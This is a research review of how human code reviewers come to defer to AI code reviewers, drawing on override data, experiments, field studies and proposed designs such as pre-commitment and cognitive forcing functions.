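Companies can report the same override rate even when their AI reviewers differ widely in accuracy. For example, three companies' AI reviewers might each block 1,000 changes, and staff at each company might override 20 of the blocks, a rate of 2%. At Company A, the 20 overridden blocks are wrong and the other 980 are correct. At Company B, 300 blocks are wrong, but an override needs a director's approval, so developers usually rewrite their code instead. At Company C, 300 are also wrong, but nobody looks closely enough to notice, and the 20 overrides are for urgent fixes. At both B and C, developers rewrite about 280 changes unnecessarily.

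People may also have easier ways to dismiss a finding than using an override. If most disagreements at Cloudflare end in a "won't fix" reply, the 288 overrides are only a small part of all disagreements.

A high acceptance rate is just as ambiguous when a company requires acceptance. At Cloudflare, an AI agent reviews reports on serious incidents, and a report isn't complete until its authors have addressed every finding. An acceptance rate of 100% there would reflect company policy, whether or not the findings were useful.

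Dismissals don't prove that a finding was wrong either. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title as the article, Trębacz says that several times she thought the AI was wrong about her own code and learned that it was right only after an hour of investigation. A busier developer would have dismissed the comment, and it would have appeared in the company's data as another apparent false alarm. Trębacz also says that people at OpenAI have started to rely on the reviewer and may treat its approval as proof that code is safe to release.

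A company would need more than counts to tell the explanations apart. Independent engineers could examine a random sample of blocking findings without knowing what the developers did about them. The company could also make overrides easier for some teams, or occasionally insert a finding it knows is wrong and see how developers respond.

| Test | Accurate findings that people check | Costly overrides | Compliance without checking |
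|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers examine a sample of blocking findings | Nearly all are correct | Many may be wrong | Many may be wrong |
| The company makes overrides easier | The override rate stays low | The override rate rises | The override rate stays low |
| The company inserts a wrong finding | People override it | People recognise the mistake but comply | People comply without noticing the mistake |

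The explanations can overlap. An AI reviewer's findings may be accurate, and people may also have stopped checking them. The lack of checking does little harm until the AI starts making mistakes.

Cloudflare may already have some of the data it needs, because it can track a rule from advice to enforcement. Suppose developers dismissed 30% of the findings under one rule while it was advisory, but only 1% after Cloudflare enforced it. If the rule and the models had not changed, the findings would be about as accurate as before, so most of the extra compliance would come from the threat of a block. Cloudflare could then ask developers whether they had come to agree with the rule or had given up disputing it.

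It would also help to record why people dismiss or override a finding, because "the AI is wrong", "the rule doesn't fit this case", "I'll fix it later" and "this is an emergency" call for different responses. The AI team should deal with reports that the AI is wrong, and the owner of the standard needs to hear when a rule doesn't fit. If developers keep promising to fix things later, somebody should check whether they do.

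All of these measures start with a finding, so they leave out the breaches that the AI missed. To find those, engineers would have to read a random sample of the changes it passed, and because breaches are rare, they might read hundreds before finding one. It would take less work to plant known breaches in test changes and count how many the AI and the human reviewers each catch.

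## How reviewers' scrutiny changes when an AI has already judged

To learn how carefully people read the code, researchers have to watch reviewers at work or compare what they do with and without an AI, because counts of dismissed and overridden findings don't show this. The closest test is a 2024 experiment in which professional developers reviewed programs with and without a review by ChatGPT. Those who had the AI review looked mostly at the code it flagged, and found no more of the planted problems than those without it. Studies of real projects also find that human review gets lighter as AI use grows, but in those projects the workload usually rose at the same time, and AI often wrote the code as well.

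### Routes to deference

Suppose the online shop's AI reviewer reads the order page, which has the forbidden database query on line 85. It comments on an unclear variable name on line 12 and a date format on line 40, then approves the change. A human reviewer opens the pull request and sees the comments and the approval before reading any code.

The AI's comments draw the reviewer's attention to lines 12 and 40. She has to read the surrounding code to decide whether the AI is right, which leaves less time for the rest of the change if she has only 15 minutes in total. She may also take the lack of a comment on line 85 as a sign that the AI checked the database rule and found no breach. A developer surveyed by Cihan and colleagues feared that reviewers would do this. The habit is easy to acquire because changes in which the AI finds nothing nearly always follow the rules, and she will seldom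 hear about the exceptions.

A fluent explanation can also lead a human reviewer to accept a false report of a breach. If the AI reviewer wrongly reports a breach in a confident paragraph that cites the rule by name, she needs to open several files to refute it, but can accept it at once. An interviewee told Newman and colleagues that some AI comments make no sense but look reasonable, so people change the code to match and introduce new problems.

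Workload makes all of this more likely, because an AI's approval gives a tired reviewer a reason to stop reading. In the same study, 41% of developers felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush, "They want an approval, they don't want a review." More than half of developers found code review more mentally draining than before AI-assisted coding.

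Responsibility also becomes less clear when an AI takes part. One developer told Newman and colleagues that anyone who runs an AI review on a colleague's change becomes responsible for verifying it, whereas comments from an automatic bot leave that job to the reviewer. Another complained of authors who submit an agent's code and expect others to check it. The author can then rely on the reviewer while the reviewer relies on the AI. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Alami and colleagues, which used interviews and simulated reviews and found that peer review creates a shared sense of accountability that an AI reviewer disrupts. Unlike a human colleague, who may have to explain an approval after an outage, an AI reviewer can't take responsibility for approving a change.

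In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of developers worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI. Yet 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% thought it had made them worse. Both could be true if AI helps reviewers catch small errors but leads them to neglect the design. In the same survey, 89% said they checked whether AI comments were valid, which helps them reject wrong findings but doesn't help them find problems the AI missed.

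### An experiment with 29 developers

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how starting from an AI review affects a human reviewer. The 29 developers they recruited had an average of 11 years' programming experience, and all but one were working professionals. The developers reviewed Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list. The researchers had planted 48 problems across the 12 programs. Most made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it, and the rest were bugs.

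The researchers analysed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, developers started from scratch. In the second, they received a GPT-4 review, which the researchers had obtained by asking ChatGPT Plus for a detailed code review in a one-sentence prompt. Developers could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, developers received a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote this review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told developers it was automatic. It represented a future AI reviewer that misses nothing important.

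| | No AI review | Review by GPT-4 | Review listing every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Problems reported per review, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Of these, added by the developer | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Different lines that the group commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
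| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews already listed 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers who started from them found few others. On average, they kept 7.1 of the 8.8 points GPT-4 raised, and they reported fewer problems of their own than people who worked alone.

Individual developers commented on about the same number of lines in all three conditions. But those who had GPT-4's review tended to comment on the same lines as one another, while those who worked alone commented on more varied lines. If a team assigns two reviewers to each change and both follow the same AI comments, the second reviewer adds less. Reviewers' attention can also be steered without AI. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first.

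The additional problems in the GPT-4 condition were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, while other problems averaged 1.8 when people found them on their own and 1.6 when GPT-4 raised them. The two raters agreed only modestly, so the difference between 1.8 and 1.6 means little. In one program, GPT-4 did not flag a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. Elsewhere it recommended comments for code that both raters thought needed none.

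The AI reviews saved no time. Developers who had one took longer on average, although the difference was not statistically significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements. Even the complete review didn't help, apparently because developers read its comments and checked them against the code. Despite this checking, developers who had GPT-4's review found few issues that it had not raised.

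Confidence did not differ significantly either. Developers whose reviews contained every planted problem were barely more confident than those whose reviews contained half of them. So a team can't use a reviewer's confidence to judge what she has missed.

Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was small. The estimated effect of GPT-4's review on finding a planted problem was almost exactly zero, but the published standard error is large enough that the review could plausibly have halved or doubled the odds. The developers also didn't know the programs, had no architectural standards to apply and received comments instead of a verdict. Current AI reviewers find far more problems than GPT-4 did, which leaves fewer for people to miss but may also make people more likely to stop looking.

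### What newer experiments add

No one appears to have repeated this experiment with a current model. Yang and colleagues, who tested models from 2026 on their benchmark of past bugs, still cite the 2024 result when they caution against trusting AI reviews too much. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of automation bias, fatigue and skill among people who review AI-written code. The newer experiments mostly vary whether reviewers believe that an AI wrote the code.

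*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 32 software practitioners reviewing four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex. Their eyes jumped about the same distance between points whether or not a passage was labelled, which the researchers interpret as equal thoroughness. The researchers had planted faults but did not score whether participants found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time improved the reviews.

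Rahman and colleagues summarise a larger experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. Labelling the revision as written by a human or by an AI made no detectable difference, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Architectural findings may pose a similar problem, since reviewers often have to understand several files before they can tell whether the AI is right.

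Neither experiment shows how reviewers behave after an AI approves a change. An AI's approval may reassure a reviewer, even though knowing that an AI wrote the code might make her more careful. The longer looks that Khojah and colleagues recorded are therefore poor evidence that reviewers stay careful once an AI has given its verdict.

### Lighter human review in daily use

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. By the end of the study, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

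| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

Either deference or overload could produce this pattern. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month both before and after adopting AI tools, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have done as much detailed reviewing as before and approved most of the additional changes without comment. If trust in the AI were the main cause, the number of detailed reviews would probably have fallen too. An approval without comment can also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review, so part of the drop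 in human review was due to company policy.

The lighter review had no visible effect on quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written changes were no more likely to lead to a bug fix by the same author within two weeks. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss maintainability. The shop's forbidden query would not show up in either measure, because the page works and nobody has reason to undo it.

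*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers in open-source AI research and development projects wrote fewer comments per thousand changed lines as signs of AI use increased. The share of changes that received a human review also fell. This decline was smaller when the analysis followed the same active projects throughout, so some of the overall decline came from a changing mix of projects.

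Adopting an AI reviewer doesn't always reduce people's work. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared 689 open-source maintainers who adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer after its release in February 2025 with maintainers who had not yet adopted it. After adoption, the maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. But the comment count may include Copilot's own comments, so maintainers may have had more to read without examining the code more closely.

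### Approving more with experience

Scrutiny might also decline gradually as a person gets used to an AI's work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for such a decline among people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. These people were judging AI-written code, not AI verdicts on code, so the study applies only indirectly to AI reviewers. But it follows the same individuals over time, unlike most of the studies of whole companies and projects.

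The researchers studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests on GitHub during seven months of 2025, submitting 11,429 reviews in total. The share of approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Just over half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% didn't change.

Yu and colleagues also sorted all the reviews by the reviewer's experience and divided them into tenths. Between the first tenth and the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The paper doesn't make clear whether the busiest reviewers dominate the later tenths, so the comparison of halves is the safer measure of how much individuals changed.

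To see whether people were becoming more lenient in general, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same repositories. In January 2025, 30.7% of reviews of AI-written code were approvals, compared with 37.8% for human-written code. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for AI-written code was about 10 percentage points higher. General leniency would have raised both rates. However, developers may have been giving their easier tasks to agents, which could have made the remaining human-written changes harder to approve. Only 26 reviewers had enough data for a within-person comparison, so this result describes the group as a whole.

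Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was usually sound and relaxed their standards with good reason. They may have been overloaded, which would fit the rise in the median wait for a review from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Or they may have become habituated and inspected the code less because earlier changes had caused no trouble. The researchers favour habituation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

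That evidence is weaker than it seems. An approval usually needs fewer comments than a request for changes, so approvals could rise and comments fall together even if reviewers still read every line. Better code would have the same effect. The agents were updated during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. They found that the typical pull request had not become smaller, and that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

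The increase also varied by agent. Approvals rose by 9.1 percentage points among reviewers of Copilot's code. The changes for Devin, Codex and Cursor were 3.8, 1.8 and −1.4 points, none clearly different from zero. However, people who reviewed code from several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, which fits a change in the reviewers better than an improvement in one agent.

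In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. Reviewers may sincerely hold that standard and still apply it less strictly after seeing many harmless changes.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports GitHub data that seem to contradict the habituation study. In its sample, the share of merged AI-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. Both results could be right if more changes get a review but each review becomes lighter. The paper also found that such results can reverse depending on reasonable choices about what to count, such as whether to treat the developer who ran the agent as an independent reviewer.

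### Losing the skill to disagree

*3100 Opinions* also describes a slower way people could come to defer to AI. The researchers built a theory from about 2,700 public articles and forum threads, using a language model for the initial coding of the texts. The theory is an account of what practitioners believe, and the researchers present it as claims for others to test.

According to these practitioners, reviewers under pressure skim, so they learn less about the code. They also write less code, so they get less practice in the skills that reviewing requires. One practitioner asked, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?" As reviewers' skill and knowledge decline, they find it harder to review the next change in depth, so they skim again. AI review can speed up this decline by replacing the discussions in which senior developers used to teach junior ones.

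In the online shop, a reviewer who had skimmed every change for a year might no longer remember why pages must get their data from services. If the AI reviewer then flagged the database query in the monthly report on 200,000 orders, she would have no basis for judging that the rule didn't fit. Having accepted its other objections for a year, she would also be more likely to accept this one.

Some practitioners argue that reviewing AI-written code sharpens a developer's eye for subtle bugs, or that AI review takes over routine checks and leaves people free to think about architecture. Others reply that people who consider only the high-level design gradually stop understanding how the code works.

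The survey by Newman and colleagues supports part of the pessimistic account. Of the developers who answered, 62% agreed that their reviews felt less like opportunities for mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed. Half found reviews less useful for learning new ways to code, and 43% found them less useful for understanding the codebase, though 38% disagreed with the latter. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that over 95% of AI comments proposed improvements or pointed out defects, while human comments also dealt with understanding, testing and sharing knowledge. Where AI comments replace human ones, some of that teaching probably disappears. None of these studies measured whether anyone's skill had declined.

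### When a person and an AI catch less than the person alone

An AI reviewer can lower the number of breaches a team catches even if every breach it reports is real. Suppose an AI catches 40% of breaches and a human reviewer catches 60%, and that the two work independently, so that the human is just as likely to catch a breach the AI missed as any other. Of 100 breaches, the AI catches 40 and leaves 60. The human catches 36 of those, so together they catch 76. In general:

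share caught together = 1 − (1 − AI's rate) × (1 − human's rate on what the AI missed)

If the reviewer relies on the AI and catches only 20% of what it missed, she finds 12 of the remaining 60. The total falls to 52, fewer than the 60 she would have caught alone.

| AI's rate | Human's rate on what the AI missed | Caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 60 |
| 40% | 60% | 76 |
| 40% | 20% | 52 |
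| 80% | 60% | 92 |
| 80% | 20% | 84 |

If the AI catches 80% of breaches, the pair still does better than the human alone, although they miss eight that she would have caught had she been paying attention. If the AI catches 40%, she has to find at least a third of what it misses for the pair to match what she found alone. If the AI catches 60% or more and the team acts on its findings, the pair can't do worse than she did alone, even if she stops reading the code.

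The 2024 experiment fits this pattern. GPT-4 listed about 42% of the planted problems, and developers working alone found about 50%. If developers given GPT-4's review had found half of the problems it missed, their final reviews would have contained about 71% of the total. Those reviews contained 50%, which implies the developers found only about 14% of what GPT-4 had missed. This estimate is rough because it combines averages with medians.

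Deference may not explain the whole shortfall, since problems that are hard for an AI may also be hard for people. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 did worse on the bugs that human reviewers had missed than on those they had caught. But in the study by Crupi and colleagues, the older GPT-4 Turbo raised few of the issues that people had raised, so its comments largely complemented theirs. How much a second reviewer adds therefore depends on the model, the kind of problem, and how carefully the person reads.

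### Rules that are not visible in the code

Claude Opus 5's overall rate on the open-source benchmark was 71.9%, high enough for the pair to gain even with an inattentive human. But the rate can differ greatly between kinds of problem. Suppose the shop's developers breach the standards 150 times in a year. In 100 cases the evidence is in the code, as with a forbidden import. Recognizing the other 50 takes knowledge that isn't in the repository, such as a plan to retire the service that a new feature uses. Assume that a human working alone catches 60% of both kinds, while the AI catches 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second.

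| | Visible in the code | Not visible in the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All breaches | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Human alone | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| AI alone | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| AI, then a human who catches 60% of the rest | 96 | 32 | 128 |
| AI, then a human who catches 20% of the rest | 92 | 14 | 106 |

Even when the human is inattentive, she and the AI together catch 106 breaches, up from 90. But the number of context-dependent breaches they catch falls from 30 to 14. To keep that number at 30, the human would have to catch 25 of the 45 that the AI misses, or 56%, which is almost her full unaided rate.

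The rates are invented, but the tests by Yang and colleagues and by Wynter suggest that current AI reviewers have this kind of weakness.

A human reviewer may also learn to trust the AI on the wrong evidence. She can confirm a correct finding about a forbidden import within seconds, but a mistake about a service that the team plans to retire may not be discovered for months, and by then nobody may connect it with the review. She will therefore mostly see cases in which the AI was right, and the approval looks the same whether or not the AI had the information it needed. If the shop tracked only the total, it would record 16 more breaches caught than before, but would not notice that 36 of the 50 context-dependent breaches now get through, compared with 20 when she worked alone.

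## Ways to keep reviewers critically engaged

Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues named useful remedies for several serious problems with AI review, such as inaccurate or long-winded comments, but none for relying on it too much. Researchers and companies have proposed many designs to keep reviewers critically engaged but have rarely tested them on people reviewing code. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on overseeing AI in general has a similar gap, because it consists mostly of conceptual arguments and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

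The first seven designs in the table change the review itself. The last four change how a team assigns reviews or checks their quality.

| Design | Errors it targets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer records a judgement before seeing the AI's | Omission and commission | Tested on laypeople in a food task |
| AI's review appears after a delay or on request | Omission and commission | Tested on laypeople in a food task |
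| Findings show the rule's text and the evidence | Commission | In use, effect on reviewers unmeasured |
| Findings show how certain the AI is | Commission | Tested on laypeople, no clear benefit |
| AI's review lists what it did not check | Omission | Untested |
| Tool groups a large change by intent | Omission | In use; a related test on code reviewers found no benefit |
| Overrides require a reason | Commission | In use, effect on reviewers unmeasured |
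| Team rotates reviewers | Both, through habituation | Only proposed |
| Team audits approval streaks and shows trends | Both, through habituation | Only proposed |
| Colleague repeats a random sample of reviews | Omission and commission | Only proposed |
| Team plants defects or wrong findings | Omission or commission, depending on what it plants | Only proposed for human reviewers |

### Recording a judgement first

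Reviewers can record their own assessment of the code before they see the AI's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this pre-commitment and recommends it because people tend to agree with an AI's decision when they see it before forming their own, and because it leaves a record that the team can analyse later. For example, the online shop could hide the AI's comments and approval from the assigned reviewer while she reads the order page's code and writes down her comments, including whether it follows the layer rules. She would then press a button to see the AI's review next to her notes.

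Pre-commitment could reduce both kinds of error. If the AI doesn't flag line 85, the reviewer can't take that as a sign that the query is allowed, because she hasn't seen the AI's review yet. If the AI reports a breach that isn't there, she already has her own opinion to compare with the AI's.

The history of code review offers some support for having reviewers read the code before they see an AI review. In the 1970s, teams inspected code in formal meetings, with assigned roles and written checklists. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites a later study by Votta, which found that inspectors found most defects while preparing alone before the meeting. Reading alone can therefore be productive, but Votta's inspectors had no AI review to ignore or defer to. The 2024 experiment with 29 developers didn't test this order either, because those who received an AI review had it from the start.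 A repeat could add a group that sees the AI review only after submitting its own.

The main drawback of pre-commitment is duplicated work, since the reviewer spends time on problems the AI has already found. It also seems to conflict with the remedy that developers rated most helpful in the survey by Newman and colleagues, which is to have authors or AI tools check a change before a reviewer does. The two can work together if the AI's comments go straight to the author. The reviewer then reads code that the author has already cleaned up, but doesn't see the AI's verdict until she has recorded her own.

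If a reviewer has to write an assessment before the AI's review appears, she could just type "looks fine" when she is in a hurry. A narrow question would be harder to answer without reading the code. For example, she has to open a file to say which layer it belongs to and which libraries it imports, and a program can check part of her answer.

### What forcing functions achieved in an experiment

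Pre-commitment is one kind of *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes a person think before completing it. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing functions in an online experiment with 199 participants. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour but less carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

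One forcing function required people to answer first, then showed the AI's suggestion and let them change their answer. The second made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, two simpler designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. Another condition had no AI.

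| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Agreement that the system was complex, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

When the AI was wrong, people did 41 percentage points worse with the simple designs than with no AI. The forcing functions narrowed that gap to 22 points, which is a real improvement but still much worse than having no AI. The three forcing functions didn't differ significantly from one another, so the results give a team no basis for choosing among them.

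Across all the questions, the forcing functions did no better than the simple designs. Since they helped when the AI was wrong, they probably made people slightly worse when it was right. The published averages imply that, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with a forcing function and 72% without one. These are rough estimates, and the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing functions are most useful where the AI is often wrong or where accepting a mistake has serious consequences. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would lead to fewer correct answers overall.

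Code review differs from this task in several ways. The AI always suggested something, so the experiment measured how people respond to wrong advice, not how they respond when the AI makes no suggestion. Everything a participant needed was in the photograph, whereas an architectural finding may depend on several files. A compulsory wait may also work differently, because the participants had nothing else to do for 30 seconds, while a developer can switch to another task. Cloudflare's AI reviewer already takes a couple of minutes, but a colleague who arrives an hour later finds its comments already there.

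Other forcing functions are questions, such as "what evidence would change your mind?", which Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking at high-stakes moments. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies forcing functions to AI-generated plans for writing tasks. It warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse or trust the system less.

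### Is the friction worth it?

Many developers already feel pressure to review faster, and a team could reasonably refuse anything that slows them down. The food experiment partly supports this objection, since people found the forcing functions more complex than the simple designs, although they did not report significantly less trust in the system or willingness to use it. Across all the AI designs, people who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose the review tool its developers preferred could therefore end up with the one that leads them to miss the most problems.

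Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that forcing functions helped people more if they scored high on *need for cognition*, meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking. The difference was clearest on the full task of choosing both ingredients. When the AI was wrong, high scorers improved from 2% to 11%, while low scorers went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount at picking out the ingredient to remove, with high scorers going from 8% to 29% and low scorers from 9% to 26%. So a simple question about one rule might help most reviewers, but an open-ended request to reconsider the whole design might help only those already inclined to do it.

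A team can also add friction to only some reviews. If pre-commitment adds five minutes to a review, using it on 1,000 pull requests a month takes about 83 hours, while using it on a random 50 takes about four. The other 950 reviews would not benefit, but the sample would keep reviewers in practice and show how much they find without the AI's help.

### Showing the rule and the evidence

Suppose the shop's AI reviewer wrongly blocks a change to a service file because the file sits in a folder with a misleading name. If the message is only "Breaks the database rule", the human reviewer has to accept the verdict or investigate from scratch. If the message also includes the text of the rule and its exceptions, the line with the import, and the fact that the AI classified the file by its folder, she can spot the mistake in seconds.

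Appajodu and Boyapati write in *Scaling Code Reviews* that Prizm, the review system at the business software company Salesforce, displays "reasoning traces" that explain why it flagged a problem. The traces are meant to let people check Prizm's conclusions instead of accepting them blindly. Appajodu and Boyapati don't report whether people do check them.

Explanations can also increase misplaced trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which the mere presence of an explanation led people to rely on an AI more, apparently because they took the explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content. In their own experiment, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw explanations did far worse than people working without AI. The explanations may not have caused this, because the experiment had no condition in which the AI gave a suggestion without an explanation.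 Mitchell and colleagues add that an AI agent's account of its reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

This objection applies mainly to explanations that argue for a verdict. A reviewer can check a quotation from the rule and a link to the offending line, but she is more likely to just agree with a fluent paragraph. It would help if ordinary code copied the rule's text from the standards document, because a language model might paraphrase it and drop an exception. Teams may also have to start recording evidence they don't keep now. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that no person or AI agent examines all of a large organisation's code during a review. Reviewers therefore lack evidence they need unless the surrounding tools have recorded it.

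Quoting the rule and the code in each finding gives reviewers more text to read. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 53% of developers said that AI comments were too wordy or complex at least half the time. Each finding could show one line of the rule and one line of code, with a link to the rest.

### Showing uncertainty and what the AI did not check

An AI reviewer could show its confidence in each finding so that people check the doubtful ones more carefully. In the food experiment, showing the AI's confidence when it was unsure did not significantly improve decisions compared with an explanation alone. Newman and colleagues suggest that tools that direct reviewers' attention could reduce the resulting bias by signalling uncertainty, but they did not test this.

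A confidence figure is useful only if it matches how often the AI is right. One way to get such a figure is from each rule's track record. If engineers had checked 40 past findings about thin controllers and confirmed 22, the AI reviewer could show both numbers beside its next finding under that rule. Engineers would have to repeat the checks whenever the company changed the model or reworded the rule. A very good record could also make people less careful about the next finding.

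Confidence figures don't help with omission errors, because a breach the AI missed has no finding to attach a figure to. In *The executive's guide*, a short article for GitHub on how teams review code, Bauer (2025) warns that developers can mistake an AI review with few comments for comprehensive validation. Bauer says some teams counter this by setting clear expectations about what AI review can detect. A general warning is easy to forget, though, so the review itself could list what the AI didn't check and what information it lacked. For a change to the shop's order history, the list might include two generated files the AI skipped, a check of the architectural standards that ran out of time, and missing information about which services the team plans to retire.

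A program can reliably list skipped files and unfinished checks because it controls them, but a language model is less reliable at identifying when it lacks the information to judge. In the tests by Su and colleagues, one model labelled as compliant about a quarter of the decisions that nobody could judge from the code. It would be safer for the owner of each standard to mark in advance whether the code alone can show a breach. The AI's review could then list the rules that apply to the changed files and need a person's judgement.

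None of the experiments described so far tested such a list. If every review ended with the same six lines, people would soon stop reading them, so the list should contain only items that are relevant to the change. The list could also mislead reviewers, who might assume that the AI had properly checked everything not on it.

### Arranging a large change by intent

Most review tools show a change file by file. Appajodu and Boyapati say this stopped working at Salesforce once AI tools increased code volume by about 30% and pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Review time for the largest pull requests levelled off or fell, which the company took as a sign that reviewers were no longer engaging with them.

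Salesforce redesigned its review process around what the developer was trying to do. Prizm first divides the code into chunks without splitting functions or files. It sorts these into broad groups by purpose, then merges related groups based on dependencies, shared files and similarity of meaning. A reviewer might therefore see a new database field, the service that reads it and the page that displays it together, even if they are in distant folders. Prizm also draws on work items, earlier pull requests and past defects, and reveals this context in steps, drawing attention to architectural decisions and security-sensitive code. The analysis can take up to five minutes for a large pull request, but Salesforce runs it in the background and stores the result so reviewers don't have to wait.

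Grouping should help reviewers catch breaches of architectural standards that are visible only across several files. If the shop's order page and a payments module start to depend on each other, a reviewer is more likely to notice when the two imports appear side by side. Grouping could also hide a problem, because a reviewer who accepts the label "add order history" may not ask why one of the files in that group touches payments.

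Salesforce has published no measurements of how Prizm affects what reviewers find. The closest test on code reviewers, *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), involved no AI. It compared reviewing several mixed changes at once with reviewing the same work as smaller, self-contained changes. It found no difference in how many defects reviewers caught, how well they understood the reasons for the change, or how long they took. Grouping may matter more for a pull request of 1,000 lines, but the result is a reason not to assume that tidier presentation improves reviews.

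*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes a similar tool. It summarises a developer's intent from the conversation with the AI coding agent, scores how far the code has drifted from that intent, and highlights the parts that most need a person's attention. Engineers gave the intent summaries a thumbs-up in 101 of 112 ratings. This suggests that they were plausible, but the ratings don't measure whether the summaries improved code review.

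Seeing the drift score, which runs from 0 to 100, appeared to have a small effect on authors. Those who saw the score reduced it by about six points more from one version of a change to the next than those who didn't. However, authors chose whether to use the interface that displayed the score, and the difference was not significant in a second statistical test.

The highlighting worked less well. On 208 changes with a known problem, at least one of the tool's top five findings was in the right place only 9.8% of the time, even though the test excluded problems that nobody could have found from the diff alone. This rate was still about three times that of Meta's existing AI reviewer. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, so newer models may do better. But a reviewer who read only the highlighted code would have missed the known problem in most of these changes, so the highlighting could cause the omission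 errors it should prevent.

Meta also used these displays to let some authors review their own changes. Developers later reverted 0.33% of the self-reviewed changes, compared with 0.17% of ordinary ones. Meta attributes no defects to the self-reviewed changes, and the two groups probably contained different kinds of work, so the higher rate doesn't show that the displays failed, nor does it show that they made up for the lack of a colleague's review.

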